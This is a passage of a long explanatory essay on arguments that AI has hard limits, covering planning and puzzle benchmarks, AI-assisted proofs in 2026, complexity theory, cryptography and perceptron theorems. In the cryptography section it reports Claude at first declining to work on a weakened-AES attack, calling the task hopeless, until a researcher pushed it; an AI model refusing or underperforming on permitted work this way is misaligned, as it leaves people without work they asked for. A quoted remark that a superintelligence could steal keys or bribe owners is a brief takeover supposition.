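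Marcus then offered a bet of his own, that he and Davis would find plenty of failures within a day if OpenAI gave them free access to GPT-4. Alexander declined because he expected the same. Alexander was interested in how often a model fails, while Marcus was interested in whether a determined critic can make it fail at all. Marcus would still win his bet if a model's failure rate fell from one question in two to one in ten thousand.

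To settle whether the general problem has gone, somebody would have to write many new questions of each type, keep them private, fix the marking in advance and run every question several times on every model. If the companies had fixed only particular questions, scores on the new questions would be well below scores on the published ones. Another test is to change a question in a way that should not affect its answer. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes how Apple researchers did this with school arithmetic. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190 because the size of the kiwis doesn't affect the count, but several models subtracted the five. On such questions, one small model's accuracy fell by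 about 65 percentage points, while the accuracy of o1-preview, OpenAI's best model in the autumn of 2024, fell by about 17. Mitchell also reports that GPT-4 did far better on programming problems published before its training data ended than on later ones.

These results support Marcus's claim for the models of 2023 and 2024. They also show the problem shrinking in better models, which his account gave no reason to expect. However, he limited his claim to language models working without symbolic systems, which are programs that use explicit rules. Models now write and run such programs during a task, and companies train them by trial and error as well as on text. Marcus has since argued that this vindicates him. He has a point, because nobody has tested how far text prediction alone would have gone. But the models learned to use these tools largely through more training, rather than through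 the built-in knowledge of the world that he had recommended.

### Stacking blocks

Planning became a test case at about the same time. Subbarao Kambhampati, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues at Arizona State University began publishing their results in June 2022 with *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*. Their main test was Blocksworld, a toy problem from the early years of AI in which a hand moves one block at a time and can only pick up a block with nothing on top of it. The model reads the rules, the starting arrangement and the goal in English, and must write a complete sequence of moves, which an ordinary program checks. The standard set has 600 problems with three to five blocks.

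The team also disguised the same problems in a version called Mystery Blocksworld, where "pick up" becomes "attack", "stack" becomes "overcome", and so on. The logic is identical, so a conventional planning program solves both versions equally easily. A model that relies only on having seen a lot of text about stacking blocks should do much worse on the disguised version.

GPT-3 solved six of the 600 ordinary problems, even with a worked example in the prompt. Later models had these scores without an example:

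| Model | Released | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 34.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 35.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 97.8% | 52.8% |

In February 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues published a position paper whose title began *LLMs Can't Plan*. They argued that a language model spends the same amount of computation on every word it writes, however hard the problem, so it cannot be searching for a plan and must be recalling something similar. The near-zero scores on the disguised problems fitted this argument very well, but o1-preview solved half of those problems seven months after the paper was published.

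OpenAI had trained o1-preview to write a long chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. This lets it use more computation on harder problems. Theorems limit what such a network can compute in a single pass, and a chain of thought also loosens those limits. The Arizona team regarded o1 as a new kind of system, which is fair, since their argument had explained what the older kind lacked. But readers who took "LLMs can't plan" as a forecast about products over the next few years were wrong within months.

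The same team found that o1-preview solved only 24 percent of problems that had six to twenty blocks and needed at least twenty moves. When they gave it 100 problems with no solution, it recognised 27 as unsolvable and wrote an impossible plan for 54. A conventional planner solved all the standard problems in a fraction of a second each. In late 2025, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp compared newer models with LAMA, a well-known planning program, on new and much harder tasks. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA. Disguising the tasks still lowered GPT-5's score, but by less than it had lowered the scores of earlier models.

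### The Tower of Hanoi

*The Illusion of Thinking*, which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in June 2025, tested new reasoning models on puzzles that the researchers could make larger. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player has three pegs and must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves and ten need 1,023. The models had to list every move, and the researchers ran each puzzle 25 times at each size.

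On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as the ones trained to reason. On medium ones the reasoning models did better, and beyond a certain size every model scored zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well with up to about seven disks and failed completely with ten. Supplying the correct procedure in the prompt hardly helped. Near the size at which they failed, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. The researchers suggested that the models might have a basic limit in general reasoning, and many journalists reported that Apple had shown that AI cannot reason.

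Within days Alex Lawsen, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, posted a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which began partly as a joke and listed Claude as an author. He objected that some of the solutions exceeded the models' output limit. He also pointed out that Apple had marked the models as failing to get six or more pairs of people across a river in a three-person boat, which is impossible under the puzzle's rules. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves for fifteen disks, several models wrote a correct one.

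The objection about length is only partly right. If a move takes about ten tokens, the word-like pieces that models write in, thirteen disks need over 80,000 tokens, which exceeds the limit of 64,000. Ten disks need only about 10,000. Textbooks contain the program for the Tower of Hanoi, so writing it is weak evidence of reasoning. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests in July 2025 and found that models still had trouble at around eight disks, even when they had to give only a few moves at a time. The same models easily solved river crossings with more than a hundred pairs when given only solvable versions. But these must have involved a bigger boat, which allows a simple repeated routine to work for any number of pairs.

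A sudden collapse can also happen without a limit on reasoning. If a model gets each move right 99.5 percent of the time, and one mistake ruins the solution, its chance of success is 0.995 raised to the number of moves. That gives 53 percent for seven disks and less than 1 percent for ten. Catching the mistakes prevents this kind of failure. In November 2025 Meyerson and colleagues solved the puzzle with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They gave the models the strategy, asked for one move at a time and had several copies vote on each move. Apple's observation was accurate for individual models writing out a long solution unaided, but organising the work differently removed the limit.

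### From a failed attempt to a proof

An unsolved mathematical problem is a strict version of the test that Marcus and Alexander needed, because the training data cannot contain the answer. Nobody can change the standard of success afterwards, either.

In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems that can take specialists days. Existing models solved under 2 percent, and the mathematician Terence Tao thought the hardest problems would resist AI "for several years at least". Six weeks later OpenAI reported a score of about 25 percent. In July 2025, when models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the mathematician Daniel Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was now clearly on the horizon, and answered "Obviously not" (reposted in Willison, 2025). He noted that contestants spend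 an hour and a half on a problem, while research takes months or years. He listed long-term planning, consistency and a lack of training data among the obstacles, but allowed that some of them might soon disappear.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The function equals zero at infinitely many points, and the hypothesis is that all of these points lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute named it one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for solving each.

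On 10 August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had told an unreleased version to "take a real stab" at the problem. Its first 650 ideas failed. Sumner told it to try again, and for a day and a half it directed about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. This led to a result on a related question, the proportion of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros that lie on the critical line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 percent do, and Claude raised that bound to 67.2 percent.

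Even 100 percent would not have proved the hypothesis, because stray zeros could still exist. Similarly, the proportion of whole numbers that are perfect squares shrinks towards zero as one counts higher, yet there are infinitely many squares. In Howlett's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math*, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard praises the new idea but sees "no pathway" from approaches like these to the hypothesis, and Anthropic did not expect one either.

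AI models were also solving other famous problems. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. A model also solved an Erdős problem from 1966 without the probabilistic language that earlier attempts had started from, yet Tao told Nature that the solution implied a new link between numbers and probability. In July a model helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* relayed the view that models could not yet give reliable step-by-step proofs of conjectures, which are much harder to produce than a counterexample that a computer can check by multiplying it out. On 8 September, about seven weeks after that counterexample made news, OpenAI resolved the Millennium problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to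 Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 10,000 AI agents directed by the company's mathematicians found that solutions can "blow up".

On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so people can confirm that a proof is valid without reading it. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) lists the tests that volunteers ran over the next two days. Lean's own checker accepted every module, as did four checkers written independently by other programmers. The volunteers also confirmed that the final theorem is the Riemann hypothesis as already defined in Mathlib,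 Lean's shared library. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof as correct, in an announcement quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

Alpöge and Claude produced the proof together. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a note in which Alpöge says that he picked the two ideas to combine and found the right setting, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The argument adapts a method that had settled a simpler version of the hypothesis by using polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this repetition, so Claude suggested imitating it with a very long chain of operations called theta lifts. Because Alpöge contributed to the proof, it does not show that an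 AI can do such work without a mathematician, as Sumner's experiment had attempted.

### How long the doubts lasted

Litt's "obviously not" preceded the proof by sixteen months. It still seems right as a description of what anyone could see in July 2025. Reading it as a forecast that the proof was decades away would have been a mistake, though many people did believe the proof was that far off. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Tao had recently suggested 2050 for a proof with AI's help. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and was 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz notes that many users there rarely update their numbers, so the informed view was probably somewhat earlier, though still well after 2026.

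Forecasts given as probabilities are harder to fault. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) surveyed experts in November 2025, and the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. This happened ten months later. Williams reports that superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave a 10 percent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved before the end of 2026. One surprise does not show that 10 percent was wrong, since events given that probability should happen one time in ten. But these forecasts all underestimated progress, and the misses came within a single year.

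Maynard's remark came exactly 100 days before the proof. Nothing has refuted it, because he was talking about the approaches Claude used in August and the proof took another route. Someone who heard only that a leading mathematician saw "no pathway" to the Riemann hypothesis would have drawn a false conclusion, even though the remark was true.

The objection that companies tried many problems and publicised the ones that suited their models is much weaker here than it was for AI's earlier successes. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who notes that people had for decades singled out the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the warning sign of dangerously capable AI. The result does not answer conceptual doubts about machine mathematics, such as Roger Penrose's claim that mathematical insight is beyond any computation, which have to be judged on their premises. Tao had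 said in March that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. Alpöge's description suggests he was right, as the Go experts had been about what their game required.

### What is still difficult in December 2026

Nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the Riemann proof from beginning to end. Maier reports that a version in ordinary prose, which he drafted with Claude, ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he chose not to publish it. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich thinks the computer's check makes the proof very likely right, but he told Golden (2026, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*) that he did not understand it yet. Finding a valid proof is a different task from explaining to people why the theorem is true, and a computer can check only the first.

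Much of what AI does badly is work that a program cannot check. When a program can check the answers, a company can let a model make millions of attempts in training and reward the ones that succeed, and a team of agents can discard thousands of bad ideas overnight. There is no such automatic check for choosing a research question, running a project for months or judging whether an essay is any good. Williams suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast.

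In The Yale Review, Mitchell points out that skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks in people but not in AI systems. Models that beat people at advanced mathematics have sometimes failed at elementary-school problems. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in late 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and saw no easy fix. The proofs of 2026 are weak evidence against his claim, because they come from a field in which a computer can check the work.

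Physical work has improved more slowly. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a simulated robot had to do 50 household jobs, many of which take several minutes and involve opening, carrying and arranging things. The winning team earned 26 percent of the available credit, including credit for partly finished jobs. Robots have had a year to improve since then, but the causes of the difficulty remain. The internet holds very little data on how hard to grip a wet glass, and simulators handle cloth, liquids and friction poorly. A robot that practises in a real kitchen can make only one attempt at a time, in real time, and a person has to clean up when it fails.

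## Complexity theory and the difficulty of tasks

New methods cannot overturn a formal bound, though they overturned many of the claims about chess, driving and language models. In 1974 the computer scientist Michael Rabin predicted that such bounds would inevitably limit AI. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) recounts his argument that many reasoning tasks involve logical deduction, which in general takes a great deal of computation. He and Michael Fischer had just proved one such bound. Any algorithm that can decide every statement about adding whole numbers needs, in the worst case, a number of steps equal to 2 raised to a power that grows exponentially with the length of the statement.

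### The argument from intractable tasks

In two 2014 blog posts, the novelist and technologist Ramez Naam used a newer version of this argument against the idea that an AI could improve itself to godlike intelligence almost instantly. He wrote that most interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. A dollar bought trillions of times more computing power than in the 1950s, but simulating molecules was still hard. He thought designing better minds was probably similar.

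Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, wrote in Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us* that theorists had proved some mathematical problems would always be challenging or impossible for computers. He concluded that people able to extend what computers solve "need never fear for lack of work".

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen filled in the missing steps in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Without its intermediate conclusions, the argument has six premises:

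1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or worse.
2. Such tasks can be solved only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger cases than other agents can.
4. Solving slightly larger cases brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. If each AI makes little difference, all AIs together make little difference.

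These premises imply that AI will never matter very much. This conclusion is stronger than Naam's or Myhrvold's, but their arguments also need something like the first three premises. Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows but rejects the premises.

### Chess and Go on larger boards

Complexity theorists study chess and Go on boards of any size because they measure how the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that deciding who can force a win from a given chess position is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems an algorithm can solve in exponential time. John Robson proved the same for Go, under a common version of the rules, in 1983. Unlike NP-hardness results, these proofs rule out a polynomial-time algorithm without assuming that P ≠ NP.

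Computers beat the world's best Go players despite the theorems about the game's difficulty. Those theorems describe how the work grows as the board grows, but a real Go board always has 361 points. A board of fixed size has finitely many positions, so in principle a program could look up the right move in a table. Nobody could build that table, because Go has about 2 × 10<sup>170</sup> legal positions, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Perfect play on the real board may well be out of reach, but the theorems do not prove it.

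The theorems are also about perfect play, which nobody achieves. To win, Deep Blue and AlphaGo only had to make fewer or smaller mistakes than their opponents. Gwern points out that Myhrvold undermined his own argument by choosing chess and Go as examples of what AI could already do.

### Protein folding

Naam also mentioned protein folding. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. In one simplified model, the amino acids sit on the points of a grid and are of two types, those that repel water and those that don't. The best fold has the most pairs of water-repelling amino acids next to each other. In 1998 two groups of researchers proved that finding the best fold in models of this kind is NP-hard.

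DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of real proteins without searching through the possible folds, which are far too numerous. It learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over several decades. In 2020, many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. DeepMind has since released predictions for over 200 million proteins, which *Introductory Notes* (*Dædalus*, 2026) calls nearly all known proteins.

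AlphaFold is consistent with the theorem, because natural proteins are not arbitrary chains. A chain that took years to fold would be useless to a cell, so evolution kept the ones that fold quickly. *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic* warns against concluding that folding is easy in general. Nobody has described exactly which chains evolution kept, so nobody has proved whether folding them is easy or hard. AlphaFold also relies on evolution by comparing a protein with its relatives in other species, and it is less accurate when few relatives are known.

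The mistake in premise 1 is to treat a task as hard because it belongs to a hard family. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) illustrates this with the satisfiability problem. The input is a list of conditions, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the question is whether all the conditions can hold at once. The problem is NP-hard, but that does not make every list hard. For instance, a fast algorithm exists for lists in which each condition mentions only two statements. Rabin's prediction has the same gap, because a bound on deciding every statement about numbers does not show how long it will take to prove a particular one, such as the Riemann hypothesis.

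### The travelling salesman

The traveling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. It is NP-hard, and popular articles often use it as an example of what computers cannot do. In 2006 a team of mathematicians found a tour of 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no tour was shorter. Yet according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can't solve all problems, computer scientist says* (2023), a few hundred points would take a supercomputer years.

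The number of possible tours of 85,900 points has more than 386,000 digits, so the team could not try them all. Instead, they used one program to improve a good tour repeatedly by exchanging some of its links for shorter ones. Another program solved an easier problem that ignored some of the rules for what counts as a tour. Dropping rules cannot make the best answer longer, so the answer to the easier problem is a lower limit on the length of any real tour. The program then put back rules that its answer had broken, which raised the limit. When the limit reached the length of the best tour found, the team knew that this tour was the shortest. The calculation took about 136 years of processor time across many machines.

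Researchers can use the same kind of limit to work out how much longer a tour could be than the shortest one, even when nobody can find the shortest. By 2007 they had a tour of 1,904,711 of the world's cities and towns, about 7.5 million kilometres long, that was at most 0.0474 percent (about 3,600 kilometres) longer than the shortest.

A defender of premise 2 can reply that shortcuts have limits too. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) concedes that much of AI consists of rules of thumb for problems that are intractable in the worst case, but adds that even a superhuman intelligence will be unable to solve some kinds of problem well, "even approximately". Assuming P ≠ NP, this is true of the version of the salesman's problem in which the cost of travel between two cities can be any number. No fast algorithm for that version can guarantee a tour that costs less than twice the minimum,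 or even a thousand times the minimum. On a map, however, going straight from one city to another is never longer than going through a third. This allows a fast algorithm whose tours are never more than 50 percent longer than the shortest possible, and practical programs usually do far better.

### Ways past a worst-case bound

These cases used six ways of getting useful answers to a problem that is intractable in the worst case.

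| Way past the bound | Chess and Go | Protein folding | Travelling salesman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical inputs | Positions that arise in real games | Natural proteins | Real maps and chips |
| Approximation | Strong moves instead of perfect ones | Shapes accurate to about the width of an atom | The 1.9-million-city tour |
| Randomness | Random games to judge Go positions | Mainly in training | Random starting tours |
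| Special structure | Patterns on the board | Similarities between related proteins | Detours are never shorter |
| More resources | Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second | Decades of laboratory data | 136 years of processor time |
| Changing the problem | Beating an opponent instead of solving the game | Learning from known shapes instead of simulating physics | Not used |

Randomness is useful when a small chance of error is acceptable. One popular test for prime numbers has at most a one-in-four chance of passing a number that is not prime. After 50 independent repetitions, the chance of a mistake is less than one in 10<sup>30</sup>, so a hardware fault is a more likely source of error. But most complexity theorists think that randomness alone never makes an intractable problem tractable.

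Outside mathematics, changing the problem is probably the most useful of the six. If a warehouse robot is bad at finding its way around, for example, its owner can put barcodes on the floor to guide it.

### How much a small advantage is worth

Premise 3, that the best agent can solve only slightly larger cases than others can, is right if all the agents use the same exponential algorithm, because faster hardware then lets them solve only slightly larger cases. A full search of chess moves is one example. But agents can also use different methods. The largest travelling-salesman problem solved exactly grew from 49 cities in 1954 to 85,900 in 2006, and faster computers could not have made this possible without better algorithms.

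Naam applied this premise to the design of AI itself. He calculated that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70 percent as intelligent as itself. The calculation assumes that the team could only build an AI as intelligent as itself, although it had just built one twice as intelligent.

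His second post started from a more consistent assumption, that an agent with an intelligence of 1 can build one with an intelligence of 2. Under the square rule, an agent with intelligence *I* can then build one with intelligence 2√*I*. Successive generations have intelligences of 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on, levelling off at 4. Naam was right that this is not a runaway explosion, but it ends with an AI four times as intelligent as the people who started it, though it is unclear what that means in practice. The calculation also assumes fixed hardware, and Gwern objects that an AI could obtain more computers.

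Premises 4 and 5, that small advantages bring small rewards and make little difference in the long run, are weak wherever there is competition. In 2016 the best chess program was rated 476 points above world champion Magnus Carlsen's peak. At that difference, the program would be expected to score about 94 percent against him and, if no games were drawn, to win 99.8 percent of five-game matches. Similarly, an investor who beats the market by one percentage point every year will eventually be much richer than everyone else.

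Premise 6, that if each AI makes little difference then many together also make little difference, doesn't account for how easily software can be copied. Producing a human Go champion takes 15 years or more of training and a large pool of talented children, while a champion program can be copied onto a spare computer.

None of this proves that AI will be powerful. Gwern concludes that complexity theory shows only that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent. To derive a limit on AI from the theory, someone would have to work out how performance on particular tasks depends on computing power, and what that performance is worth.

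### Where hardness does bind: cryptography

Cryptographers look for problems with no shortcuts. Worst-case hardness is not enough, because a cipher that is easy to break for most keys is useless. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a cipher based on an NP-hard problem much like dividing parcels into two equal loads. Their keys had a hidden structure that let the intended recipient decode messages quickly. In 1982 Adi Shamir showed that an attacker could exploit this structure too.

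A good modern cipher blocks most of the ways in the table. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects much of the world's data, has 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible keys in its smallest version. Keys are chosen at random, so there are no easy typical cases. Approximation fails because a key with one wrong digit produces gibberish. More resources do not help much, since trying every key at a rate of a billion billion per second would take about ten trillion years.

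But nobody has proved that AES, or any other cipher in common use on the internet, is hard to break. Such a proof would settle whether P equals NP, and probably more. Cryptographers instead rely on decades of failed attacks, sometimes combined with a reduction showing that breaking a cipher would also solve some famous problem. The security of these ciphers is therefore a hardness observation, which a better method could overturn.

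### What AI found in cryptography in 2026

AI began to find better methods in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in the field. The work cost roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of 67 million.

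The attack still takes exponential time, so doubling the length of the keys would restore HAWK's security. But efficiency was the main reason to want HAWK, and its designers withdrew it, as Wetmore (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), finds it worrying that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. Claude had applied known tools more thoroughly than anyone before.

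Anthropic also asked Claude to attack a weakened version of AES that scrambles the data seven times instead of ten. Claude at first would not engage with the problem, writing that earlier runs had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find". A researcher replied that models tend to think such tasks are impossible and so do not try. After several more messages like this, Claude found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best previous one, which showed that it had misjudged the difficulty of the problem. The improved attack is still far from practical, and it does not work on the full cipher.

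The most serious result so far came on 30 November. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) describes a quantum algorithm, produced with unreleased Claude models, that in theory beats every known attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards the American government chose to protect data from future quantum computers. For the key sizes in use, however, the algorithm is much slower than older attacks. A review group of 21 cryptographers called its computing requirements "galactic" and estimated that the number of operations has at least 302 digits. Here the difference between growth in theory and speed in practice favours the defenders. The group thinks it reasonable to expect better versions of the attack, and Anthropic is somewhat less confident in the standards over the long run.

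Nobody has suggested going back to older ciphers, which a large quantum computer would break. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and others have joined the American National Security Agency in urging a fast move to the newer ones. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports rumours that AI models have made discoveries too dangerous to publish. If the rumours are true, the public record of failed attacks is no longer complete and is therefore weaker evidence that a cipher is safe.

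In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026). Complexity theorists had used the hypothesis for more than 25 years to estimate the difficulty of other problems. It held that the worst-case time needed to solve the satisfiability problem with three statements in each condition grows at least as fast as 2<sup>*cn*</sup>, where *n* is the number of statements and *c* is some fixed positive number. A disproof does not make the problem tractable, because a running time can grow more slowly than any exponential and still faster than any polynomial.

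The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who credits both OpenAI and Anthropic with the disproof, lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent. He raised it to 96 percent after both companies released proofs of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, on 23 November, as he explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). Under this conjecture, computing a quantity called the permanent of a table of numbers takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. Within about a month, AI disproved one supposed limit on computation and proved another, which also applies to AI. Whether P equals NP is still open.

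Green thinks ciphers like AES, in which both parties share a secret key, will probably hold up well because their designers deliberately made them messy. Public-key ciphers, which let strangers communicate securely, are a greater concern. They need a mathematical problem with enough structure to give the recipient a shortcut, and people have found only a handful that seem to work. That structure may also give an attacker a shortcut, as happened with Merkle and Hellman's cipher.

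### Long-range prediction

Predicting a chaotic system, such as the weather, has a different kind of limit, because tiny errors in measuring the present grow exponentially. If errors double every two days and a forecast becomes useless when its error is 100 times the original, the forecast is useful for about 13 days. Extending it to 26 days requires measurements 100 times more accurate, and 39 days requires measurements 10,000 times more accurate. Meteorologists put the limit for day-to-day weather at about two weeks.

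More intelligence does not supply the missing measurements, so this limit is likely to hold for any AI. But it applies only to predicting the details. A forecaster can still say that July will be warmer than January. People can also sometimes control a system they cannot predict. Nobody can say which way a broom balanced on a hand will be leaning in a minute, but many people can keep it upright that long by continually correcting it.

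### Hardness as a measure of AI

Keith Adams, an engineer who helped start Facebook's AI laboratory, gives the best recent defence of arguments from complexity in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026). He complains that people who fear superintelligence reason from the word "intelligence", which nobody can define. Hardness has a definition, and theorems about it apply to every program, however clever. He suggests that anyone who wants barriers around AI should build them from hard problems, as cryptographers do, and he expects natural hard problems to constrain AI even if nobody builds barriers.

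Adams is right that complexity theory rules out some things people casually attribute to a superintelligence, such as perfect play at every game or the best answer to every planning problem. It is also useful to engineers, who should stop looking for a fast algorithm that always finds the exact answer once they learn that a problem is NP-hard. But Adams wrote in April that serious people were mostly not worried about AI making cryptography obsolete, because complexity theory is such a strong mathematical structure. Events over the next seven months made that confidence look too high, although no widely used cipher has been broken.

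The larger problem is that natural hard problems limit people too. In a passage Gwern quotes, Aaronson says that P ≠ NP would limit all classical digital computers and plausibly human brains. To defeat humanity, robots would only need better rules of thumb than ours, not a quick way to solve every NP problem.

Cryptography is different because an attacker has to solve a hard problem that the person with the key does not. *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that complexity theory sets no practical bounds on AI, but that some ciphers would probably withstand even a superintelligence. It adds that this probably wouldn't matter much, because a superintelligence could get what it wanted without breaking them. An attacker can steal the key, bribe its owner or look for mistakes in the software. Claude Mythos Preview had found such mistakes in several major cryptographic libraries before it attacked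 HAWK.

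## Theorems about what particular networks can compute

The theorems about chess, protein folding and the travelling salesman apply to every algorithm. Researchers have also proved much tighter limits on particular designs of neural network, some of which cannot solve problems that a child can. Like the bound on sorting by comparison, these limits have a narrow scope, and changing the design can remove them. They have caused a lot of confusion because people apply them to machines they don't cover.

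### Exclusive-or

The simplest neural network is a single threshold unit. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built learning machines, which he called perceptrons, from units like this. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are right.

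No choice of weights lets a single unit compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Call the weights *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> and the threshold *t*. Each possible pair of inputs imposes a condition:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ *t*.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so *w*<sub>1</sub> > *t*.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so *w*<sub>2</sub> > *t*.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> ≤ *t*.

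Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> is greater than *t*. This contradicts the last condition.

A second layer solves the problem. Unit A outputs 1 if at least one input is 1 (both weights 1, threshold 0.5), and unit B outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1 (both weights 1, threshold 1.5). A final unit subtracts B from A and outputs 1 if the result exceeds 0.5, which happens only when exactly one input is 1.

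| Inputs | A | B | A − B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied a stronger machine, with a layer of detectors between the image and the final unit. Each detector examines some of the image's points and can compute anything from them, but training adjusts only the final unit's weights.

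Minsky and Papert proved that such a machine can compute parity (whether the number of black points is odd or even) only if at least one detector examines every point in the image. Their proof uses the fact that rearranging the black points does not change their number. If the machine is right about every arrangement of *k* black points, its average total over those arrangements is also on the correct side of the threshold. This average is a polynomial in *k*, and its degree, the highest power of *k*, is at most the number of points that the largest detector examines. As *k* goes from 0 to *n*, the number of points in the image, the correct answer switches *n* times, so the average must cross the threshold at least *n* times. A polynomial cannot cross a level more times than its degree, so some detector must examine all *n* points. Exclusive-or is the case *n* = 2. If each detector examines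 one point, the average is a straight line, which cannot cross the threshold twice.

They also proved that the machine cannot determine whether a figure is in one piece if each detector covers only a small part of the image. A figure with three long horizontal bars, one above another, shows why. At each end, a short link joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom bar. The figure is in one piece when the two links go to different bars, and in two pieces when they go to the same bar. This is exclusive-or again, with the two ends as inputs, and no detector covers both. Letting a detector's points lie anywhere in the image does not help much, because the number of points that some detector must examine still grows without limit as the image gets larger.

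### The decline of neural networks

Many people in AI concluded from these results that neural networks in general were a dead end. That conclusion follows only if training more layers would not help. Minsky and Papert offered only their intuitive judgement that extending the perceptron to many layers would be "sterile", and they called for research to confirm or reject it.

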